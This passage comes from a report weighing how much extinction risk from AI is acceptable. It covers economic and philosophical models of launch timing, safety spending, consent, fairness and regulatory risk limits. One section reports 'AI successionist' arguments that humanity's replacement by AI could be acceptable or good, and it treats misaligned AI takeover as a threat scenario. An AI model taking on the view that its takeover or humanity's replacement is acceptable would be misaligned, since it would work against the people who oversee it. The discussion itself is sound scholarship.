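The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach far more cautious results in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026). They consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals suit human welfare and it corrects any that prove flawed, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without such AI. With a discount rate of 3% and no gain in life expectancy, a benevolent planner would accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction at γ = 1. The limit falls to 0.28% at γ = 1.5, a value the economists consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at γ = 2.

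They also consider catastrophes that come later. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. This is consistent with the limit of 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years carries only about 0.3% of the total weight. If the AI starts out with suitable goals but may turn lethal after 50 years because it fails to correct them, the planner accepts a probability of about 1.2% that it will. If the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

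Growiec and Prettner attribute their low thresholds to γ, but the value they place on life matters at least as much. They set welfare to zero at a minimum level of consumption and express today's consumption as a multiple of it. Their published thresholds fit a multiple of about 47,000, as if life were worth living on anything above a dollar a year. When γ is above 1, extra consumption at that level adds almost nothing to welfare, so a year of life becomes enormously valuable by comparison. The last two columns of this table follow from their formulas.

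| γ | Risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 430 years of consumption, or about $20 million for someone who consumes $47,000 a year. Jones valued a year of life at $250,000. With his value of six years of consumption, the planner's threshold at γ = 1.5 would be 16% instead of 0.28%. A higher γ still makes the planner more cautious, but thresholds far below 1% require a value of life that no government agency uses.

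A weakness of both models is that most estimates of γ come from studies of ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner concede that it is unclear whether the same value should apply to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. There are also no observations of how much people who are already well off would value a fiftyfold rise in income, and the difference between γ = 1 and γ = 2 matters most in that range.

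### Paying to make AI safer

Both of Jones's models treat the risk as fixed, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones does not call that response optimal, but it suggests that societies will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

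How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If society also gives modest weight to a future population as large as today's, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

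Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The rule for judging a pause similarly gives more weight to the pause effect than to the size of the danger. If spending could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk instead of half, optimal spending under Jones's formula would be zero.

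A 1% risk is below every threshold in the table from his earlier paper, so all those people would launch AI at that risk, but they might still want to spend a great deal to reduce it. With γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would launch AI at any extinction risk up to 45%, yet would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk.

The second figure is less extreme than it looks because growth is so fast. At 30% a year, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back only about seven years. When consumption grows that fast, avoiding a one-in-ten chance of extinction is worth a delay of several years. Expecting AI to bring rapid growth can therefore be a reason to favor slowing it, at least if slowing it reduces the risk.

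### What the calculations leave out

Jones acknowledges that safety investment might lower the risk, and that it may then be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. His thresholds would apply only from that point. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds safety research into a model of a frontier lab without assuming that anyone knows how productive that research is. In one scenario, doing safety research first leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports the risk and the lost value separately, so readers must decide how much of one to trade for the other.

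Other economists question the assumptions and measures used in these calculations. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If some misaligned systems would leave people alone, a given chance of misalignment would be less dangerous, and a higher chance would be acceptable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models of this kind indispensable, but argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave much of a good life unspecified. Aaronson's Faust parameter illustrates the problem, because he wanted answers to deep questions, which neither income nor life expectancy measures.

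Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the first is much worse, and that this could justify lower thresholds.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares how selfish people and people who care about their descendants should weigh extinction against individual death. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, and that humanity as a whole has a 1% chance of going extinct. A purely selfish person treats the two risks alike and discounts the future at about 2%. Someone who also values the welfare of descendants, in a family where births replace deaths, discounts it at only 1%, because new generations make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The paper also finds that once people recognise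 the danger of extinction, they discount the future more heavily, which perversely gives them less reason to invest in preventing it.

Births also affect the largest numbers in Jones's tables, because the mortality and birth rates enter his formula only through their difference. If AI halved mortality but births fell enough to keep population growth unchanged, r would stay at 2% and the threshold at γ = 2 would again be 4.9% instead of 29%. The formula therefore places no extra value on the same people living longer rather than being replaced by new people, though most people hoping that AI will cure their own diseases would see a very large difference between the two.

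## Whose lives and which future count

Two people can agree on the risk from AI and on how much a pause would reduce it, yet want opposite policies. Suppose both think that launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a fifty-year pause would cut this to 15%. One holds a person-affecting view and opposes the pause, because most people alive today would die of other causes before it ended. The other holds an impersonal view and supports the pause, because he thinks humanity's future could last a billion years, and that raising the chance of that future by five percentage points is worth far more than the fifty years lost to the pause.

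Nick Bostrom published a calculation based on the impersonal view in 2003 and one based on the person-affecting view in 2026. The later one shocked some readers who knew him for the 2003 calculation.

### Eve and the drowning stranger

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a person-affecting view by asking whether anyone in particular could object to an act out of self-interest. If you fail to rescue a drowning stranger, the stranger could. But if you don't press a button that would create a happy person, Eve, and leave everyone else no worse off, nobody could object in this way, because Eve doesn't exist.

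*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* compares declining to create a happy person to a victimless crime, and the lack of a victim may make us doubt that it is wrong at all. The paper also gives a reason to resist this conclusion, which is that future lives could contain the joy, knowledge, achievement and love that make our own lives valuable.

On the impersonal view, the lives that extinction would prevent can outweigh everything else, so the view may require living people to make great sacrifices for a slightly lower chance of extinction. Critics of the person-affecting view object that if only the welfare of existing people matters, a generation that lived happily and left no descendants would have done nothing wrong.

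### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with the losses from going slowly. The stars in our part of the universe could support an enormous population, and their energy is going to waste. Counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimated that about a hundred trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies.

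Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the delays anyone can realistically cause or prevent, which last years or decades, would lose only a tiny part of the future. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

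The figure follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a good future would last T years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T expected years of that future, while a delay of D years loses at most D. The delay is worthwhile whenever D is less than 0.01 × T, which is ten million years if T is a billion. The number of people per year doesn't affect the result because it multiplies both the gain and the loss.

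Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian with impersonal values should put safety far ahead of speed. He added that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, since people who die before the technology arrives get nothing from it. His 2026 paper examines the person-affecting view.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. He argues that launching superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because a roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

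He starts with a launch-or-never choice. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine can hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

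(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence raised the remaining years only from 40 to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the two figures would be 98.6% and 67%.

The calculation has the same form as Jones's cutoffs, with years of life in place of economic welfare. Bostrom's limits are higher mainly because he assumes a 35-fold gain in lifespan and, at this stage, values a person's thousandth year as much as the coming one. He has since said that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

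### When another year's wait pays

Few people who want a pause want to give up superintelligence for good, so the timing model is more relevant to their dispute. In this model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk of a launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and p the probability that a launch today kills everyone. After a successful launch, each survivor lives another 1/m₁ years on average.

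Waiting a year has three effects. It adds one year of ordinary life. It costs some people their chance of a long life, because a fraction m₀ of the population dies during the wait, and a launch today would have saved those people with probability 1 − p. It also lowers the launch risk by some amount d. For short waits, the net gain in expected years is

1 + d/m₁ − m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging shows that the wait pays if

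d > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and p = 20%, the right-hand side is 0.0200 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk from 20% to about 18% or less.

The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same answer by another route. It assumes that the risk shrinks at a constant proportional rate r, which makes the yearly fall r × p. Setting this equal to m₀(1 − p) − m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

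p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk shrinks by 10% of its current level each year, this comes to 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8.1 months to fall to that level, the same delay as in the paper's table. In the table below, the second column follows from the inequality and the last two come from the paper.

| Risk of launching now | Yearly fall needed to justify waiting | Best wait if the risk shrinks by 10% a year | Best wait if it shrinks by 50% a year |
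|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 0.05 points | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

The required fall gets smaller as the danger grows, because a person who dies waiting for a launch that would probably have killed them anyway has lost little. People who think catastrophe likely can thus support a long pause even on Bostrom's terms. Very slow safety progress usually favours launching early, since waiting gains little, and very fast progress makes a short wait enough. The longest delays combine a high risk with slow progress. At a 95% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years in that cell, apparently a slip, since it matches the cell for 80%.)

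If the risk is 20%, a five-year pause has to bring it below 9.7% to break even. A pause of more than about nine years cannot break even, because too many people would die during it even if it removed the risk entirely. The fifty-year pause from the start of this section would cut the average person's expected remaining life from 1,120 years to about 370, yet it is well worth making under the impersonal calculation from 2003.

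An impersonal timing rule has the same form as the person-affecting one but replaces the death rate with h, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If a successful launch would end those other dangers, waiting is worthwhile when the launch risk p falls by more than h(1 − p) a year. With h at 0.1% and p at 20%, the required fall is 0.08 percentage points a year, about one twenty-fourth of the fall required under the person-affecting rule. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder with the same structure, in which the best time to launch is when safety is improving, proportionally, only as fast as the background danger accumulates.

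So the impersonal view does not justify waiting forever. Alexander estimates a more than 50% chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century, or roughly 0.7% a year. If all of that decline were permanent, a pause would have to lower a 20% launch risk by about 0.55 points a year to be justified, which would rule out a pause of ten million years.

### Discounting, better lives and the value of the thousandth year

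Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year of life counts equally. This table shows his results for three cases, each of which adds a new assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, shrinking by 10% a year | 50% risk, shrinking by 10% a year | 50% risk, shrinking by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
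| Discount rate of 3% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years have diminishing value (γ = 0.26) | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting at first because it reduces the value of a successful launch. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years count as about 33 and an expected 40 years as about 18. The break-even risk in the launch-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. That drop is much larger than one would expect from the waiting times for moderate safety progress, and it comes from a discount rate that many economists would consider ordinary.

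If life after the launch is much better, however, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, since people want the improvement soon. With a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year and a doubling in the quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. If the quality of life doesn't improve, the same increase lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5.

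Assuming an even better future strengthens the case for launching early only up to a point. People have to survive the launch to enjoy that future, so it can be worth waiting for better odds. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that shrinks by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 34%.

The last row of the table uses a curvature (γ) of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This γ applies to quality-adjusted years of life, whereas Jones's applied to consumption. A person with this curvature would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as Bostrom expects most people to. But they would accept the gamble if the chance of death were below 40%, which still seems bold. Researchers have estimated such values from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has been able to observe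 how people choose between 40 years and 1,400.

People's interests also conflict in ways the averages don't show. At a risk of 20%, someone with ten years left to live gains from waiting only if the risk falls by nearly eight percentage points a year, while someone with sixty years left needs a fall of only about 1.3 points a year. Old, sick and poor people therefore have more reason to want an early launch than healthy and comfortable people do. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social justice do, would make the best launch date earlier.

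Bostrom considers one view that would favor a later launch. On this "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer has little value. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young would have a great deal to lose. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over evidently still valued living longer. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

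### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk shrinks at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it more likely that safety research will speed up once someone has built AGI, meaning AI at or above human level that is ready to launch. Researchers could then study the actual system under controlled conditions, instead of only its weaker forerunners, and use its abilities to help with the work. The easy discoveries would soon run out, and progress would slow again.

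In his illustrative scenarios, the risk shrinks by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then by 25% for a year, then by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. The first 1.3 years remove about 48% of the risk, compared with 23% for five years of work at 5% a year before AGI is available.

That difference is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI were available today with a launch risk of 20%, the best pause would last 1.3 years and leave a risk of about 10%. If AGI were five years away and people could bring it forward, the best plan at the same initial risk would be to bring it forward by all five years and then pause for 1.3. At an initial risk of 1%, the best plan would include no pause.

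In Bostrom's model, people can also test the system during the pause. The probability of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, launching sooner after passes and later after failures does better than any date fixed in advance, if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on bad results.

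The case for haste before AGI depends heavily on the size of this late burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed his rates rather than measuring them. If the most useful research turned out to need years of theory first, the same method would support taking more time before AGI. The plan also needs a developer who can hold back a finished system while competitors catch up, and he estimates that any current front-runner leads by a few months. He lists many ways a pause could backfire and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

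### What existing people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that disclaimer inadequate. He argues that Bostrom cannot publish the person-affecting calculation, postpone the impersonal one and then disown the conclusions policymakers may draw. He would be especially worried if Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, read Bostrom's paper, because he thinks Amodei already has strong motives to press ahead.

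Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people alive today want. If an average person were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth taking for a life of a thousand years, he expects the response would be bafflement or derision rather than 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their true interests, and objects to a version of this paternalism that offers long life at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He would also require the informed consent of a solid majority of humanity.

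Many readers on LessWrong made a related complaint. Existing people want their children to have good lives, and many also want humanity to continue after they die. Even a calculation that leaves out future people has to count these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. That answer does not cover the wish for humanity to continue.

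Even a modest willingness to sacrifice for future generations makes a large difference to when people would launch. One critic proposed testing the case where people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, existing people do best on Bostrom's simplest timing model by waiting about nine years and launching at a risk of 32%, which gives them 774 expected years. If they accept 10% fewer, they can wait about 22 years, which halves the risk to roughly 16%.

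Bostrom answered the critics in the discussion below his paper. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is therefore worth working out separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in distant millennia. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. One supporter went further than Bostrom and argued that giving full weight to every potential person makes the billions now alive count for almost nothing.

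Public spending is good evidence that few people give the far future the same weight as themselves, which counts against the impersonal arithmetic as a description of what people want. But it is very weak evidence of how much of their own life expectancy they would give up to prevent extinction, because no government has put that choice to them.

### A 97% risk and the death of 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader of the paper used this to compare two cases. In the first, a technology would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the second, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The two are equally good in the launch-or-never model. Most people would find the first monstrous,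 but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the second even worse, because the 3% who survive in the first case could at least rebuild.

Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below that level, under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, the second of which he adds later. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing a random part of the population and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

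The distinction between a break-even point and an acceptable risk is sound, and it applies to the later models too. A break-even point is an acceptable risk only for someone who cares about nothing except the quantity being averaged. But the critic's comparison also applies to these models. In one of the cases above, launching at a risk of about 21% is still optimal under Bostrom's fuller model, and a person who would refuse to kill a fifth of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest has to explain why taking that risk is better.

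Other readers questioned whether everyone would get the longer life, since rich people or rich countries might keep the treatments to themselves. If only one person in a hundred went from 40 years to 1,400, the average would rise to 53.6 and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 25%. The other 99 would bear that risk without gaining any years. The model also gives catastrophe a value of zero, which is too high if a failed launch could leave people in lasting servitude or torment.

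Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would matter. He writes that it could make sense to postpone the launch for fifty years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five. In the simple timing model, if the current risk is 20%, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200 lowers the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting from 1.9 percentage points to 0.3. His critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he estimates nearly everything else. He thinks progress has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees this as a reason for any pause to come late.

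### AI successors

None of this arithmetic gives any value to a world in which AI systems have replaced humanity. Some people think such a world could be good, or even better than ours. Häggström calls them "AI successionists" and makes clear that Bostrom is not arguing from that position.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the view that machines could replace humanity with little loss. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and expected them to seek their own fortunes while people faded away like aged parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial, error and reward, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this change instead of resisting it.

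The philosopher Derek Shiller turned the idea into a moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that we have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He added that we may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including a capacity for better lives than ours. If so, he concluded, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to these beings.

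Christiano took a more cautious position in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He suggested that AI systems with aims different from ours might flourish in a way we could be glad of, and saw this as a possible fallback if attempts to align AI failed. He considered it an important and open question which systems we should be glad to see flourish.

This view can reverse a verdict on a pause without changing any probability. Person A in the first table of this report supported a pause that would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points but cause a loss of 2. Suppose A decides that the catastrophe would be a takeover by AI systems whose civilisation had 70% of the value of a good human future. The loss from catastrophe then falls from 100 to 30, so the pause gains only 1.5, which is less than the loss of 2, and A should oppose it. On a person-affecting view, A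 cannot reduce the loss this way, because the welfare of beings who might never exist cannot make up for the deaths of existing people.

The argument for succession also depends on the successors having lives that can go well. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they have none, they could fill the galaxy with science and industry without anyone benefiting. An argument for carefully chosen successors also does not support accepting whatever an accident produces. Shiller assumes that people decide what the new beings are like, and a takeover by misaligned AI would take that decision away from them. He also assumes that we would lose little ourselves, which excludes any future in which the machines kill everyone alive.

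Some opponents would object to replacing humanity even with a happy and well-chosen successor. They care about humanity in particular, much as parents care about their own children and would not trade them for more gifted ones. A strict impersonal view gives no weight to this loyalty, but many people would regard that as a fault in the view.

Even someone who welcomes AI successors has little reason to hurry. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a century spent finding out which systems are conscious and what they would do with the future would take up only a ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years.

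## Consent, fairness and fixed safety standards

Jones and Bostrom treat the risk of catastrophe as something people should accept if they get enough in return. Many opponents of AI development object that nobody asked the people who would die. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him about the danger. The colleague was Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science who gave the estimate of more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Coxon's charge would have some force even if the odds were much better, because betting a neighbour's house without asking is wrong however likely the bet is to win.

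### Whose consent?

A strict consent requirement would forbid companies to create any risk of extinction until everyone exposed to it had agreed. No company could get consent from eight billion people, and the same rule would let anyone stop airliners from flying over their house. Most people who appeal to consent therefore ask for less, such as a large majority or a decision by elected governments. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also wants democratic processes to settle questions about governing frontier AI. But a vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to the result.

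The strongest reply is that people would also die because of delay without having agreed to it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of them, a one-year pause would lead to about six million deaths. On this argument, consent cannot settle whether to pause because no available option has everyone's consent.

Defenders of a pause can answer that disease would kill those six million, whereas a company that launched a lethal system would be killing people itself, and many people think killing is worse than failing to save. This answer is stronger for a company that stops voluntarily than for a government that stops everyone, because preventing a rescue is worse than not attempting one. How wrong it is to prevent a rescue depends largely on how likely the rescue is to succeed. Regulators already make dying patients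 wait for drug trials, and most people accept this because an untested drug may do nothing or do harm.

### Who gains from the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but the gains from AI may go mostly to a few people. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of killing ten people, each of whom counts death as a loss of 100. One of them owns shares in the company and would gain 60, while the others would gain 2 each. The average gain of 7.8 exceeds the average expected loss of 5, so the launch passes a cost-benefit test. But it fails Fischhoff's test that everyone must gain, because nine of the ten would gain only 2 against an expected loss of 5.

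If the shareholder shared the gains equally, all ten would come out ahead. So the fairness objection is partly an argument for redistribution. It could even become an argument for speed, given Bostrom's point that poor and sick people have the most to gain. That would require a believable promise, made before the launch, to share the gains.

Another remedy is to make developers carry more of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand higher interest from careless developers, giving developers a reason to be careful. This could work for disasters that the financial system would survive, but not for extinction, because investors have no reason to charge extra for the risk of an event that would kill them too.

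### Voluntary and imposed risks

Most people seem to judge imposed risks more harshly. If Starr's ratio of 1,000 to 1 were right, someone who would accept a 1% risk of death from an operation she chose would accept only a 0.001% risk imposed by someone else. Otway and Cohen thought any such ratio was speculative because it depended on the size of the benefit. When they refitted the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks, the lines crossed.

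The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein doubted Starr's explanation as well as his number. They asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as dread, control and how well science understands them. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of their 1980 paper, notes their suggestion that the accepted view of involuntary risk might need revision. Involuntary hazards also tend to be beyond people's control and able to kill many at once, and these qualities may explain much of the demand for strict standards. A repeat of the group's 1978 study with US residents, almost forty years later, found nearly the same ranking of hazards. Dread had become more important, and it now depended more on whether a risk was voluntary and controllable, which lends some support to Starr's explanation.

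Extinction from AI scores badly on all these qualities, so either explanation predicts that the public will tolerate very little risk of it. The explanations differ on what would raise that tolerance. A referendum might help if people mainly resent having a risk imposed on them. It would do little if they mainly dread a disaster that nobody understands, but in that case progress in understanding AI systems might help a lot.

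The public may still be wrong. According to *Risk within Reason*, society often gives too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of failing to act, and it also overreacts to frontier technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate. An economist might attribute much of the fear of AI to these two mistakes.

### Irreversibility and precaution

Starr relied on trial and error to find acceptable risks, but nobody could correct an extinction or a permanent loss of control. Christiano expects such a loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

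Part of this objection fits within ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose that a good future with AI is worth 100, a future without it is worth 70, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Launching is worthwhile at any risk below 30%. Suppose also that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average risk is 21%, so launching now has an expected value of 79. If a year of research would reveal the true risk, people could launch at 2% and refuse at 40%, raising the expected value to (98 + 70)/2, or 84. Waiting therefore gains 5, minus whatever is lost by delaying a year. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, considers the case for radical efforts to keep options open overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible.

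Some people go further and refuse an irreversible gamble even when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The main reply is that the deaths during a delay are irreversible too. A defender could answer that, unlike extinction, those deaths leave others alive to learn from any mistake.

The precautionary principle extends this thinking to dangers that nobody can measure. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, the principle implies that even if p(doom) figures rest on little evidence, as Shendruk complains, that is no reason to carry on as before. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes this position in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO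 loszuwerden* (2026), where he wants AI companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people.

Applied consistently, the stronger version of the precautionary principle would also forbid a pause, because nobody can prove that a pause is safe. A pause might leave people poorer, and poverty increases the risk of death. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. This is a good argument against costly rules about minor hazards, but a weaker one when the risk is extinction, since slower growth does not normally threaten to end humanity. Alexander's worry that a world without AI might collapse anyway is harder for a precautionary opponent of AI to answer.

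### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Engineers in some dangerous industries work to fixed numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

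Russell applies this approach to AI in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if we accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, we should accept only a one-in-100-million to one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

These factors imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% in a decade, which is about 1% a year. The table below compares several limits with a 10% risk over ten years, using the same units.

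| Limit | Highest risk allowed over ten years | How far a 10% risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| US aviation, for someone in the air the whole time | 1 in 11,000 | 1,100 times |
| UK nuclear, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| Russell's laxer limit for extinction | 1 in 10 million | 1 million times |
| Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 10 million times |

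The nuclear and aviation rows compare one person's risk of dying, since extinction would kill that person along with everyone else. This comparison favors AI because it gives no extra weight to the deaths of everyone else or to the loss of the future. Regulators usually set separate, stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. If the loosest of these limits were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would allow a yearly extinction risk of about one in eight trillion.

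The table also assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the decade. If it all comes from one launch, the survivors might enjoy the benefits for much longer than a decade. Averaged over about 1,050 years, a one-time risk of 10% would just meet the upper UK limit. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would be long enough for that averaging, but the average would do little to reassure someone who faces the whole risk on the first day.

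The first atomic bomb test is a closer match, because it was also a single event that some physicists feared might kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark uses it as a precedent in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. By this account, Arthur Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. A 10% risk is about 300,000 times greater. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the equivalent probability of losing control of superintelligence, which he calls the "Compton constant".

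Supporters of AI can reply that these limits were never meant for a technology with such large benefits. US regulators compared nuclear power with coal, so a country that rejected a dangerous reactor could still generate electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a laxer limit, and doubt that AI is comparable to any other industry. Jones's cost-benefit thresholds of a few per cent are thousands of times laxer than the "broadly acceptable" nuclear limit. Limits on the risk of killing 1,000 people also vary widely, which suggests that regulators have not found a single correct level of acceptable risk. But large benefits will not persuade someone who rejects cost-benefit reasoning about imposed risks.

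### Thresholds for frontier AI

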